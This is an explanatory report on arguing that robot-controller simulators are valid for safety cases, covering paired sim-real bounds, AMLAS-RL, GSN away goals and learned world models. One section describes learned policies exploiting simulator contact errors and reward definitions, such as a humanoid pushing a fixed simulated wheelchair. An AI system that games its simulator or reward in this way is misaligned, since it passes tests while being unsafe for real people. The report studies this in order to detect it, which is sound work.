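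These layouts test the controller rather than the simulator, but they can help the simulator's argument if the team uses them to choose which missions to repeat on the real vehicle. A collision near a dense cluster may depend on a few centimetres of stopping distance, so the simulator's accuracy matters more there than in the open. The team has to exclude such missions from its estimate of the collision rate, because scenarios chosen for causing failures don't show how often failures happen in ordinary use.

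### Five levels of comparison

The property claims are about parts of the simulator, while the top claim is about collisions in whole missions. A team can compare the simulator with reality at several levels between the two.

| Level | What the team compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | The next state, given the same state and action | Small errors can build up over a mission. |
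| Whole trajectory | The path through a mission | It covers only the states that this controller visits. |
| Value of a policy | The average total reward | Errors in different directions can cancel out. |
| Ranking of policies | The order of several policies by score | All the scores may be too high. |
| Verdict | Pass or fail | It takes many missions and applies to one controller. |

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, explain how the first three levels are related. If a simulator gives the right probabilities for the next state after *every* state and action, it also gives the right probabilities for the trajectories of every policy. Because a policy's value depends only on its trajectories, the simulator then gives every policy the right value, and so ranks the policies correctly. If each simulated value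 is within $\varepsilon$ of the real one, the simulator correctly orders any two policies whose simulated values differ by more than $2\varepsilon$.

The reverse does not hold, because a simulator can reproduce one policy's trajectories perfectly and still be badly wrong about states that policy never reaches. Matching only the value of the best policy is an even weaker standard. If the task is to choose among slot machines, a simulator can meet this standard by getting the best machine's average payout right, even if its payouts for the other machines are far off.

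A higher standard of accuracy isn't always worth the effort. Dann and colleagues give the example of a room where a television shows static. A simulator that leaves out the static doesn't match the real trajectories, but it gives every policy the right value if the static doesn't affect the task. Similarly, the delivery vehicle's simulator doesn't need to model the colour of the shelves unless the colour affects the range sensors.

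Verdicts don't fit neatly into this order. Whether a vehicle collides depends on its trajectory, so a simulator with the right trajectories also gives the right collision probability. A simulator with the right values may still get that probability wrong, because a faster arrival can offset an extra collision in the total reward. Verdicts are also sensitive to small errors near a threshold. The delivery vehicle's controller only just meets its requirement for reaching the goal, so a tiny error could change the overall verdict, but the same error wouldn't change the verdict for a controller that succeeded 90% of the time.

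Most published research addresses the levels furthest from the verdict. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review from October 2026, covers 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. In these studies, 107 compare sensor data or perception, 96 compare driving behaviour or trajectories, and 37 compare vehicle dynamics. Only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions, and eight report pass rates or how often the automated system had to hand over control. Sixty-one studies use measures from at least two of these four groups, and three use all four.

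The counts show what researchers measured but not how well they measured it. Even a study with all four kinds of measure may not establish how they are connected. According to the review, a discrepancy matters to a test if it changes the system's behaviour and that change alters the test result, and each of these two effects needs its own evidence. A more realistic image may leave the behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can change the result if the vehicle is close to its braking threshold. The review therefore calls for sets of paired simulated and physical runs that report all four combinations of pass and fail, and that separate routine scenarios from those near a threshold.

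### What a bound on single steps can prove

Simulation lemmas are mathematical results for deriving behaviour over a whole mission from very accurate measurements of single steps. They rarely reduce the number of real missions needed to support a safety limit, and the calculation for the delivery vehicle shows why.

Let $e$ be the per-step error, meaning that for any state, action and set of states, the simulator's probability that the next state falls in the set is within $e$ of the real probability.

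Now imagine a real and a simulated vehicle that start in the same state and use the same controller. Because their next-state probabilities differ by at most $e$, it is possible to link the chance events in the two worlds so that both vehicles reach the same next state with a probability of at least $1-e$. As long as they have stayed together, the same holds for the next step. The probability that they separate at some point in $H$ steps is therefore at most $1-(1-e)^H$, which is never more than $He$. A collision can happen to one and not the other only if they have separated, so for any outcome $A$:

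$$\left|P_{\text{real}}(A)-P_{\text{sim}}(A)\right|\le He$$

A mission lasts up to 250 steps. With a per-step error of 0.001, the bound is

$$250\times 0.001=0.25$$

A simulator with this small per-step error could understate the collision probability by 25 percentage points, when the limit on that probability is 10%. The more exact expression $1-0.999^{250}$ gives 22 points, which is also too large to be useful. Guaranteeing the 2-point tolerance in the tree's top claim would require a per-step error of at most 0.00008.

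The bound is so loose because it assumes that any departure from the simulated path, even in the middle of an empty floor, could lead to a collision. The definition of $e$ is also very strict. If the real vehicle always ends up a thousandth of a millimetre further on than the simulator predicts, the two never reach exactly the same state, so the per-step error is 1 and the bound allows any difference at all. Dann and colleagues suggest measures that take account of distance, so that a small displacement counts as a small error. A team that uses such a measure still has to show that small displacements rarely turn a near miss into a collision.

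A single number also ignores the fact that a simulator may be accurate on straight stretches and poor in sharp turns. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, replace it with a function of the state and the command. They compare a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator that includes random effects. For each component $i$ of the state, such as position or heading, let $m_i$ be the model's prediction after one step and $s_i$ the simulator's average result. The simulation-gap function $\gamma_i$ limits the difference between them:

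$$\left|s_i-m_i\right|\le\gamma_i(x,u)$$

Here $x$ is the state and $u$ is the command. To find the function, the team ran both from each state in a grid with every available command, repeating each simulator run 1,000 times. It then fitted the smallest function that lay above all the differences, with added margins for sampling error and for the gaps between grid points. The team designed a controller to tolerate any disturbance within these limits.

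In one test, a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller designed with an earlier gap function, which did not account for randomness, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs. Collecting the data took 8.7 hours.

The method is attractive because it bases the controller's safety margin on a measured gap, but its guarantee is limited. It gives a probability of 95.95% that the *average* trajectory meets the specification, and an average path can avoid an obstacle that individual paths hit. The proof also bounds the sampling error for only one state and command at a time, while a whole trajectory requires a bound that holds for all of them at once. The gap function is also loose, because it allows a position error of about 0.11 per step when the robot can move at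 most 0.01 per step, and it hardly varies with the state or the command.

The most important limitation for a simulator's safety argument is that Sangeerth and colleagues measured the gap between a simple model and a better simulator, and left measurements on real systems to future work. The delivery vehicle's team could apply the same method with the real vehicle in place of the better simulator, but it could hardly repeat every state and command 1,000 times.

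### Comparing verdicts directly

The alternative is to run the same missions in the simulator and in reality and compare the outcomes. *SimVerity* (August 2026) does this for AI agents that control smart-home devices. It defines two quantities for a property such as "the light is off". Let $V_{\text{sim}}$ and $V_{\text{real}}$ be the verdicts in the simulator and in the home. *Verdict fidelity* is the probability that they agree, and *false clearance risk* is the probability that a pass in the simulator becomes a failure in the home:

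$$\text{VF}=P(V_{\text{sim}}=V_{\text{real}})\qquad \text{FCR}=P(V_{\text{real}}=\text{fail}\mid V_{\text{sim}}=\text{pass})$$

In 240 trials with real lights, the simulator gave a pass every time. Whether the real home agreed depended on what counted as success:

| What counted as success | Failures in the real home |
|---|---|
| The system reported that the command was complete | 240 of 240 |
| The system reported the light's correct state | 20 of 240 |
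| A camera saw the light in the correct state | 42 of 240 |
| The light was in the correct state after settling | 0 of 240 |

The 42 failures on camera lasted less than a second and did no harm. Delays this short can matter for a moving vehicle. At 1 metre per second, a brake that responds a tenth of a second late adds 10 centimetres to the stopping distance. A test that checks only the final state could miss such a delay.

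Before relying on the camera, the team also checked that it could distinguish a lit light from an unlit one, and rejected sessions in which dusk or bright sunlight made this impossible. The team counted missing or doubtful evidence as an abstention, not as agreement. The delivery vehicle's team would likewise need to check that the contact sensor on a foam obstacle registers gentle touches, since an unreliable sensor would make the simulator look better than it is.

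*SimVerity* also tried to predict false clearances. The team estimated failure rates from earlier trials and finalized its predictions before testing them on an arrangement it had not measured physically, in which a door sensor switches on a lamp. The passes came from the real home's software connected to virtual devices, not from the simulator. In all eleven test sessions, the predictions were more accurate than a baseline that ignored which property was being tested. However, a simple table of each device's past delays was more accurate than the predictions in seven of the last eight sessions, when the team controlled the lighting. A model of where the simulator fails may therefore be most useful when conditions change, though the experiment did not establish this.

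Adding a second simulator did not help, because it gave the same result as the first on every case that both could assess. Accepting only cases that passed in both lowered the false clearance rate on camera from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because the second simulator's clock was too coarse to assess a quarter of the cases. Agreement between two simulators is therefore poor evidence that either is right.

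### A worked bound for the delivery vehicle

The same idea gives a simple bound on the vehicle's real collision probability. Every real collision happens either in a mission where the simulated vehicle also collides or in one where it does not. If $d$ is the probability that the two outcomes disagree, then

$$p_{\text{real}}\le p_{\text{sim}}+d$$

Suppose that a new release, much safer than Imrie and colleagues' controller, completes 99 simulated missions without a collision. If its collision probability per simulated mission were 3% or more, the chance of completing all 99 without a collision would be at most $0.97^{99}$, or just under 5%. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the simulated collision probability is below 3%.

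Next, the team sets up 59 missions in both the simulator and the warehouse, and the outcomes agree every time. Because $0.95^{59}$ is also just under 5%, the team can be 95% confident that the probability of disagreement is below 5%. Combining the two results gives

$$p_{\text{real}}\le 0.03+0.05=0.08$$

Each bound has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 10%. The team can therefore be at least 90% confident that the real collision probability is no more than 8%, which is within the 10% limit. Unlike the single-step calculation, this one needs no assumption about how the simulator's errors develop or whether they come from the wheels, the sensors or something nobody listed.

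However, the 59 pairs include 59 real missions. If none of those missions ended in a collision, they are enough on their own to conclude with 95% confidence that the real collision probability is below 5%. This bound is lower and more certain than the one that uses the simulator.

Pairing can be worthwhile when collisions are more common and the simulator predicts them. Suppose a controller collides in 6 of 114 real missions and the simulator predicts all six. The real missions alone limit the collision probability to about 9.1% at 90% confidence. With no missed collisions in 114 pairs, the probability of a missed collision is at most 2.6% at 95% confidence. If 5,000 simulated missions limit the simulated collision probability to 6%, the combined bound is 8.6%. The gain is modest, but the pairs also provide evidence about the simulator, which the real missions alone do not. To support the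 tree's top claim, with its tolerance of 2 percentage points, the team would need 149 pairs without a missed collision.

Only missed collisions count against this claim. The team should still record false alarms, because too many would lead it to reject good controllers.

The calculations depend on how the team chooses and counts the missions:

- Both sets of missions are independent random samples from the mix that the vehicle will face in service.
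- The team decides how many to run in advance and counts every one. It does not stop early after a lucky run or leave out a mission that went badly.
- The controller, the simulator and the vehicle stay the same throughout.
- Both halves of a pair have the same layout and use the same definition of a collision.
- Nobody has used these missions to adjust the simulator or to choose the controller.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If the team runs all 59 real missions in one afternoon, the missions share a floor, battery and temperature, and a single cold day might change many of the outcomes together. For example, in six of the last eight sessions in *SimVerity*, the 12 trials produced exactly the same pattern of outcomes, so the later trials added much less information than the same number of independent trials would have. Spreading the missions over several weeks and vehicles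 would make the sample more representative.

### Why retraining voids the paired result

The disagreement rate depends on the controller as well as the simulator, because the 59 pairs test the simulator only in the states that one controller reached. If that controller always kept half a metre away from obstacles, the simulator could overstate the wheels' grip without changing any of the 59 outcomes. A retrained controller that passes within 5 centimetres might then avoid every obstacle in the simulator but hit many of them in the warehouse, and nobody could have predicted this from the 59 agreements.

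Retraining also makes such errors more likely to matter. Dann and colleagues point out that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial step, which a policy can learn to exploit repeatedly. The old result therefore cannot serve as a random sample of how the simulator performs with new controllers. *SimVerity* similarly limits its measurements to the conditions that produced them, and the team would have to measure again if any of those conditions changed.

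The team can keep its software tests, and it can keep its measurements of the vehicle within the range they cover. It has to run new pairs with the new controller to re-establish the link from those measurements to the collision probability.

A bound that held for every possible controller would avoid this work. With that aim, Dann and colleagues propose building simulators through a game in which one player improves the simulator while an opponent looks for the policy whose simulated and real values differ most. In experiments on control tasks, this reduced prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions most important to the policies. To use the method for the delivery vehicle, the team would need real data from wherever the opponent's policies drive it, and some of those policies would drive it into the obstacle.

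## Joining the simulator's argument to the controller's safety case

Tolerances and paired missions are evidence about the simulator. They matter for safety once someone uses a simulated result to argue that a particular controller is safe. The controller's safety case therefore has to cite the simulator's argument wherever it relies on the simulator. A learned controller's safety case does so at least twice, because developers both train and test the controller in simulation.

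### Where the simulator enters AMLAS-RL

Imrie and colleagues' AMLAS-RL adapts AMLAS, York's method for assuring machine-learning components, to reinforcement learning. It keeps the six stages of the original *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), which run in parallel with development. At the end of each stage, the team writes part of the safety argument by filling in a pattern with that stage's evidence. If the team finds a problem, it may have to return to an earlier stage.

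| Stage | What it produces | Where the simulator enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Safety requirements for the controller | It doesn't, but this stage starts from a description of the real environment that the simulator will have to match. |
| 2. Safety requirements | Requirements that engineers can train and test against | The simulator has to be able to measure them. |
| 3. Data management | Data requirements and their justification, a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan | The training plan names the simulator, and the data requirements cover its accuracy, completeness and relevance. |
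| 4. Model learning | A development log, the trained controller and internal test results | It generates the training experience and runs the internal tests. |
| 5. Verification | Verification results and a log | It runs the verification team's missions. |
| 6. Deployment | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour | The real vehicle should replace it. |

In Stage 2, engineers normally translate the system's requirements into requirements for the component, such as how many pedestrians a detector may miss. The delivery vehicle's requirements need no translation, because its controller has complete control of the vehicle. Imrie and colleagues point out that it is hard to define a "safe" action for a single state, so engineers have to judge whole sequences of steps. The controller's case therefore depends unusually heavily on the simulator, because engineers can't judge a sequence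 one step at a time, as they would check labels on photographs, and need something to compute how the vehicle responds to each command.

AMLAS uses Stage 3 to produce datasets for training, internal testing and verification. AMLAS-RL produces three plans instead:

- The *training plan* sets out the simulator, how missions start and end, and what the team records. The delivery vehicle's developers planned to train it for 500 missions and then decide whether it needed more.
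- The *internal test plan* is for the developers' own tests, in this case 1,000 missions with randomly placed objects.
- The *verification plan* comes from an independent team, which looks for conditions in which the controller fails. The developers cannot see this plan while they work.

The simulator's argument joins the controller's safety case at Stages 3 and 5. Stage 3 needs a claim that the simulator is good enough for training, and Stage 5 needs a claim that simulated test results hold for the real vehicle. Imrie and colleagues support neither claim with measurements because their vehicle exists only in simulation.

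### What the vehicle study found

The verification team ran random missions and missions that started near the obstacle. It also built a simplified mathematical model of a mission, which tracks the remaining energy, the distances to the obstacle and the unsafe zones, and whether the vehicle has arrived or crashed. The team used 5,000 more simulated missions to estimate the probability of each change of state. It then calculated the overall results with PRISM, a model-checking program.

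| | Internal tests | Random missions | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal (at least 60%) | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones (limit of 20 per mission) | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Collided (at most 10%) | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude from the random missions and the model checking that the vehicle complies with its requirements. This is generous, because even with 5,000 missions the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the true success rate in the simulator might be below 60%. The limit on unsafe zones also applies to each mission rather than to the average.

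The two methods gave similar collision rates, 5.4% and 5.8%, which makes it less likely that the 500 random missions were a lucky sample. But the model's probabilities came from the same simulator, so model checking would reproduce any error in the simulated grip.

The paper also contains errors that a reviewer of a real case would have to resolve. Its reward formula subtracts a cost that is already negative, so as printed it would reward collisions. The formal versions of the requirements swap the states for a collision and for reaching the goal. A collision rate of 7.56% is impossible in exactly 1,000 missions. The results suggest that the software used the correct sign for the cost and did not swap the states, but a reviewer would have to check the code. Even a perfect argument for the simulator would not cover these errors, because they belong to the controller's own case.

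Imrie and colleagues advise returning to Stage 3 because the controller failed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Stage 6, which they describe but do not carry out, would cover whole deliveries, including the tasks before and after the drive, and record the sequence of steps that led to each failure. If the controller still failed, the team might add a safeguard that replaces a dangerous command with one known to be safe.

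The team planned to repeat the study with a physical robot, such as a Husky, after training it in another simulator, Gazebo. As of early December 2026, no follow-up seems to have been published. In a related project, researchers at the University of York applied AMLAS to a robot arm that learned in simulation. The researchers there concluded that the choice of simulator and the simulated set-up both need assurance, with evidence about how accurate the physics engine is and how closely the set-up matches the arm's real surroundings.

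*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a study of another wheeled robot, suggests what the missing evidence might look like. A Clearpath Jackal drove through a laboratory that matched the simulated layout. Its success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% in 500 real trials, while its safety rate hardly changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%. The researchers had trained it to be cautious, which may explain why sensor noise and delays reduced its success rate but not its safety rate. Even a tenth of that drop in success would be too much for the delivery vehicle.

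### Citing the simulator's argument with an away goal

An away goal is GSN's symbol for a claim that another module supports. It lets the controller's team cite the simulator's argument without copying it. Tola and Larsen use one in a preliminary safety case for an autonomous combine harvester, published in the *Proceedings of the 18th International Overture Workshop*. They wanted to show that in dense fog or heavy rain, or when its sensors are inaccurate, the harvester stops before hitting anything. Testing this with real animals hidden in the crop would be unethical.

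They ran 12 simulations, covering two maps of obstacles, speeds of 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, and two values for the sensors' minimum range. The maximum range was always 2 metres, a worst-case value for fog or heavy rain. The fog and rain tests succeeded, but the harvester ran over obstacles in some tests with inaccurate sensors. The diagram therefore includes evidence for fog and rain, and a dashed outline where the evidence about inaccurate sensors should go.

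The diagram also contains an away goal for the validity of the simulation model. Tola and Larsen greyed it out because nobody had compared the model with a physical harvester, and they write that the results count as evidence only if the model is validated. This is a good use of the notation, since a reviewer can see at once that even the successful results are provisional.

The simulator's module would then have to support a more precise claim than "the model is validated". A harvester travelling at 3 metres per second that sees an obstacle 2 metres ahead has to slow down at

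$$\frac{v^2}{2d}=\frac{3^2}{2\times 2}=2.25\ \text{m/s}^2$$

even if it reacts instantly. The tests represent rain only as a shorter viewing distance. An argument for the model would also have to cover braking on wet soil, or the away goal would appear to support a result that it doesn't.

For the delivery vehicle, the controller's module could look like this:

```
G1 (goal): Controller release 3 collides in at most 10% of missions
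           of up to 250 steps, at up to 1 m/s on dry, level concrete.
  S1 (strategy): Argument over simulated collisions and their
                 transfer to the real vehicle
    G2 (goal): The collision probability of release 3 in simulator
               version 1.4 is at most 7.4%.
      Sn1 (solution): Results of 500 random missions
    Away goal (from the simulator's module): In missions of up to
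           250 steps, at up to 1 m/s on dry, level concrete, the real
           collision probability of controller release 3 is at most
           2 percentage points above its probability in simulator
           version 1.4.
```

The numbers add up to 9.4%, which is within the limit. If the simulator's team has to weaken its claim, the controller's team may no longer be able to support its own top claim, even though its test results haven't changed. Someone therefore has to tell the controller's team about every such change.

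Nothing in this fragment mentions training. If both subclaims are true, the controller meets its collision limit however it learned to drive.

### Why training and testing need different claims

Suppose the warehouse floor has a friction coefficient of 0.35, but the training simulator uses 0.5. A vehicle braking as hard as it can from 1 metre per second stops in 10.2 centimetres in the simulator and 14.6 centimetres on the real floor. The controller learns to start braking 12 centimetres from an obstacle, because this saves time and always works in the simulator.

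If the team tests the controller in a separate simulator with the correct friction, the vehicle hits the obstacle and the team has to correct the error and retrain, which takes time but hurts nobody. In the training simulator, the vehicle stops 1.8 centimetres short of the obstacle every time, however many missions the team runs.

Sound tests do not make the claim about training unnecessary. A flaw in training may produce a controller that fails only in rare conditions, and a few hundred test missions may not include them. Teams also retrain controllers that fail. Suppose that an unsafe controller has a 5% chance of passing the tests by luck, and a flawed training simulator keeps producing unsafe controllers. If the team tests 20 of them independently, the chance that at least one passes is

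$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

The team can reduce this risk by running fresh tests on the controller it finally chooses and by reporting how many earlier controllers failed. Better training also helps, because fewer unsafe controllers reach the tests.

The claim about training allows larger errors than the claim about testing, but it has to cover far more behaviour. For example, the claim might be that any policy with a high simulated score relies only on motions that the real vehicle can perform. The simulator doesn't have to predict how often such a policy collides. The crude water model for Maloney and colleagues' robotic fish was good enough for this kind of claim.

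Some inaccuracies make training better but testing worse. A team may vary the simulated friction far more than it varies on real floors, so that the controller learns to handle unexpected conditions. The collision rate across those simulated floors would be a poor estimate of the rate in the warehouse. If the team uses the same software for testing, it has to change the settings and state in the argument which settings each claim covers.

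### Learned policies that exploit simulator errors

In the hide-and-seek game and the Open Ant experiments, learned agents exploited errors in simulated contact. *Into My Arms* (2026) describes a more worrying case, in which a humanoid robot, AIREC, learned in simulation to transfer a person from a bed to a wheelchair. The researchers had fixed the simulated wheelchair in place, and some policies learned to push hard against it to help position the person. The same push would tip over a real wheelchair.

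The researchers enlarged the invisible shape that the simulator uses to detect contact with the wheelchair, rather than letting the simulated chair move and tip. Policies then learned to keep further away, and the real robot no longer touched the chair. The change did not make the chair's simulated physics more accurate.

A safety argument can use such a fix, but it can then claim only that the simulator is good enough for policies that don't touch the wheelchair, not that it predicts what happens when the robot pushes the chair. The team also needs evidence that the real robot doesn't touch the chair. That evidence holds only if the real bed and chair are where the simulation had them, because the robot replayed a recorded motion without adjusting it. If the chair were a few centimetres out of place, the robot could touch it again.

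The wheelchair error was easy to understand once the researchers saw the behaviour, but a team can't rely on spotting every such error by eye. The team can search for policies that score suspiciously well, check for unusual forces and rapid commands, and replay the best policies on hardware with a dummy load. It should also repeat the search after each correction, because retraining may expose a different error.

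A policy can exploit the reward even when the simulator's physics is accurate. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a delivery vehicle that learns to always drive in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its cargo. A simulator could reproduce every movement correctly and still count these deliveries as successes. *Physical AI* (2026) treats this as a separate part of the reality gap and recommends checking the simulator's definition of success against physical outcomes. For the delivery vehicle, this would mean inspecting the cargo as well as recording the vehicle's arrival.

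### What separate simulators can and cannot buy

AMLAS-RL separates the people who develop the controller from those who verify it. This helped, because the verification team thought of starting the vehicle near the obstacle. But both teams used the same simulator, so neither could detect errors in its physics. How much a test can reveal depends on what differs between training and testing:

| What differs | What testing can reveal | What can stay hidden |
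|---|---|---|
| Only the random seeds | A policy that learned particular layouts | Errors in the simulator |
| The people and their choice of missions | Weaknesses in conditions that the developers neglected | Errors in the simulator |
| The simulation software | Bugs in one program, including ones that a policy exploits | Wrong measurements that both programs use |
| The software and the measurements | Wrong friction values or sensor settings | Things that both teams left out, such as people |
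| The whole simulator, because the test uses the real vehicle | Any simulator error that affects the test missions | Conditions that the test missions didn't include |

A separate simulator with a different contact model would probably have exposed the Open Ant's sliding gait. It would not expose the friction error in the earlier example if both teams took the value of 0.5 from the same data sheet. Suppose each of two simulators has a 10% chance of seriously overstating the grip. If the errors are independent, there is a 1% chance that both overstate it. If four-fifths of the errors come from a shared data sheet, that chance rises to about 8%, so adding the second simulator reduces the risk only from 10% to about 8%.

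Two simulators can also disagree. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) reports that very similar test scenarios can give considerably different results in different simulators. A disagreement is a useful warning because at least one simulator must be wrong, but the team needs a measurement from the real system to find out which.

For the delivery vehicle, it makes sense to use a second simulator as an inexpensive filter before real missions, to reject policies that depend on quirks of the training software. Measurements of the real vehicle are still needed to support the claim that collision rates transfer to the warehouse.

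### How published safety cases treat the simulator

The template that Bloomfield and colleagues wrote for a learned sensor, such as a camera system that recognises objects, makes room for an argument about the simulator. It supports a claim about the sensor with evidence from development and from trials, both real and simulated. Bloomfield and colleagues compare four kinds of trial:

| Trial | Strengths | Weaknesses |
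|---|---|---|
| Everything simulated | It is potentially cheap, quick and repeatable, can include accidents, and suits reinforcement learning. | Sensor data may be unrealistic, and effects such as bumps and wet equipment may be missing. |
| Simulated surroundings with the real computing hardware | It builds trust in the hardware and can involve users. | Some inputs may still be unrealistic, and users may behave differently or feel sick. |
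| Test track | Inputs are real and can include surprises, with little risk to others. | Engineers have less control and find it much harder to repeat results. |
| Trials in the real world | Inputs are real and can include surprises. | Engineers have no control over the surroundings, and other people face more risk. |

They also warn against training on unrealistic scenes, such as ones with moving trees or impossibly fast pedestrians. A system may benefit if it learns to reject such scenes, but may not if it learns to treat them as normal.

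The template lists insufficient fidelity as a reason to doubt the trials. Its suggested remedies are simulations at several levels of fidelity, and focused trials or analysis where fidelity is lacking. The safety case therefore needs an argument that the simulator is valid, with evidence that the template can't provide. An away goal could link to that argument in the simulator's module.

A side claim has to explain how to combine the evidence from development with the evidence from trials, which Bloomfield and colleagues describe as extremely important and technically challenging. Suppose, as a simplification, that the delivery vehicle's controller is either good, with a 5% collision probability, or bad, with 15%. Evidence from development makes the team 80% confident that it is good. If the vehicle then completes 20 independent real missions without a collision, the probability that the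 controller is good rises to

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.95^{20}}{0.8\times 0.95^{20}+0.2\times 0.85^{20}}\approx 0.97$$

A team that started at 50% would need 33 such missions to become equally confident. The evidence from development therefore replaces 13 real missions, if it justifies the initial 80%. For a controller trained by reinforcement learning, much of that evidence comes from the simulator. If the team also adds simulated trials, one simulator error can weaken both parts of the argument, so the team would be wrong to count them as independent.

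Borg and colleagues wrote a safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that uses radar to detect objects and a neural network to recognise pedestrians in camera images. They followed AMLAS in full and published the complete case, along with 185 gigabytes of training and test data. All the images came from one simulator, Pro-SiVIC. One company led the network's development and another led its verification, using simulated people who had not appeared in the training images. Testing on new people guards against a network that recognises only the people it has already seen, but not against errors in how Pro-SiVIC draws people.

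The SMIRK safety case includes a claim that the test platform represents the platform on which SMIRK will operate. A simulator's argument should attach to this claim. Here, both platforms are Pro-SiVIC, so the claim is true almost by definition. Borg and colleagues acknowledge this and state that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They argue only that SMIRK is safe inside the simulator, and do not address whether the simulator resembles a real road.

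The data accuracy requirements require the labels to mark simulated pedestrians correctly, but they do not require those pedestrians to look real. The team used Pro-SiVIC's catalogue of objects, rather than traffic observations or accident statistics, to decide which pedestrians the data should include. The catalogue has no girls or female road workers, so a dataset can cover every type of pedestrian in it and still omit many who use real roads.

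The lack of variety also affects the rate of false detections. The requirement allows at most 0.1% per image within 80 metres, and SMIRK achieved 0.015% after the team added a check that rejects unfamiliar objects. But the only objects in the verification images that weren't pedestrians were cubes and pyramids, whereas a real country road has animals, signs and blowing rubbish. The simulated radar also gives all pedestrians the same signature and all the geometric shapes that of a simple sphere, which Borg and colleagues acknowledge may have affected the system tests.

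SimLingo is a driving system that takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language, such as a request to overtake. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a GSN case for it that concentrates on accepting safe instructions and rejecting dangerous ones. The top claim, that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, is annotated with the context that SimLingo runs in the driving simulator CARLA. Yu and colleagues do not argue that CARLA is valid or list its validity as an assumption.

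This omission may be serious, depending on how a reader interprets the context. If the context restricts the claim to driving in CARLA, the case needs no evidence about real roads, but it also supports no conclusions about them. Yu and colleagues seem to intend a broader claim, because they suggest that their approach could guide engineers at Toyota, Tesla and Waymo. To cover a real car, the case would need a claim that CARLA's results for accepted and rejected instructions hold on the road.

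Another context element is the claim that vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. This may describe the simulated traffic fairly, but it needs evidence if it is applied to a real street, where pedestrians react to an approaching car and some step back when it doesn't slow down. The scoring raises a similar problem. One reason Yu and colleagues give for accepting safe instructions is that the vehicle would otherwise collect too many penalty points. An engineer adapting the case for a real car would have to replace this with a reason based on what happens in traffic, such as the danger of stopping in a junction after ignoring an instruction to move on.

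## When the simulator is itself a learned model

CARLA, Pro-SiVIC and Safety-Gymnasium all compute motion from rules that engineers wrote and can inspect. Some developers of robots and cars now use generative world models, simulators that learn from recordings how a scene changes in response to actions. Engineers have no written rules to inspect in these models, so a safety argument for them needs different evidence.

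### Physics engines, reconstructions and world models

A physics engine such as MuJoCo calculates movement from equations. *A Survey* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this explicit modelling of the physical world. The friction coefficient is a number in a file, so an engineer can compare it with a measurement and correct it.

To reconstruct a real place, software fits a three-dimensional scene to camera recordings of it and can then render the scene from new viewpoints. Most errors in a reconstruction are in appearance, and engineers can measure many of them by comparing the rendered images with the original recordings.

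A generative world model predicts what the sensors will show next. In a typical design for robots, it generates the next few camera images from the latest ones and the controller's command. The controller uses the new images to choose its next command, and the loop repeats until the mission ends. A person or an AI model then judges from the video whether the robot succeeded. For the delivery vehicle, a world model would generate the next 48 sensor readings instead of images.

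Some simulators combine the last two approaches. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes a driving simulator that reconstructs a scene from recordings and uses the reconstruction to guide a generative model, which fills in what the cameras missed. In a safety argument for this simulator, developers could use the recordings to check the reconstructed parts of the scene, but not the generated parts.

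### Why the argument changes

Engineers conventionally use a trusted simulator to test an untrusted controller. Oefinger and colleagues, who measured how quickly two driving world models drift from a commanded path, point out that a world model is itself learned and unverified. They call the gap between such a model and reality "immeasurable" because the model generates futures that nobody has recorded.

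Learned world models and physics engines both predict outcomes that nobody has recorded, and a team can check either by running the same missions in reality. They differ in what engineers can conclude about missions they haven't run. If a physics engine predicts stopping distances well at 0.5 and 1 metre per second, the braking formula gives engineers a reason to expect good predictions at 0.8. A world model might predict just as well at 0.8, but engineers have no such formula and can rely only on the model's record in other tests.

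Errors are also harder to repair. The team can measure stopping distances in a world model's output, but if they are too short, there is no friction value to change. The team has to retrain the model, which may change everything else it does, so the earlier evidence about turning and sensor readings no longer applies.

World models can also fail in ways that physics engines rarely do. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) shows an object appearing from nowhere while a robot handles another one. In a different world model, an orange disappeared. The delivery vehicle's safety argument would therefore need to claim that simulated obstacles continue to exist, a claim that few people using a physics engine would think to make.

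### The action-coverage gap

A world model learns from recordings in which drivers or operators chose the actions. It estimates $p(o'\mid o,a)$, the probability of the next observation $o'$ given the current observation $o$ and the action $a$. The estimate is reliable only for combinations of $o$ and $a$ that the recordings cover. A new controller may choose actions that the drivers or operators rarely took, so the recordings contain little evidence of what those actions lead to. Oefinger and colleagues call this the action-coverage gap.

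Suppose the delivery vehicle's team trains a world model on drives by human operators, who always start braking at least half a metre from an obstacle and never hit one. If a new controller starts braking at 12 centimetres, the world model may well predict that the vehicle will stop in time, because it did in every recorded drive, and the test would then miss a real failure.

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found errors of this kind when they compared a robot arm policy's success rates in a world model with those in LIBERO, a conventional simulator that stood in for reality. The world model, trained partly on data from this same policy, underestimated the policy's success on all four groups of tasks, with an average of 42% instead of 67%. The researchers then added random noise to the policy's actions, which took the actions outside the training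 data. With the least noise, the policy succeeded 9% of the time in LIBERO but 50% in the world model.

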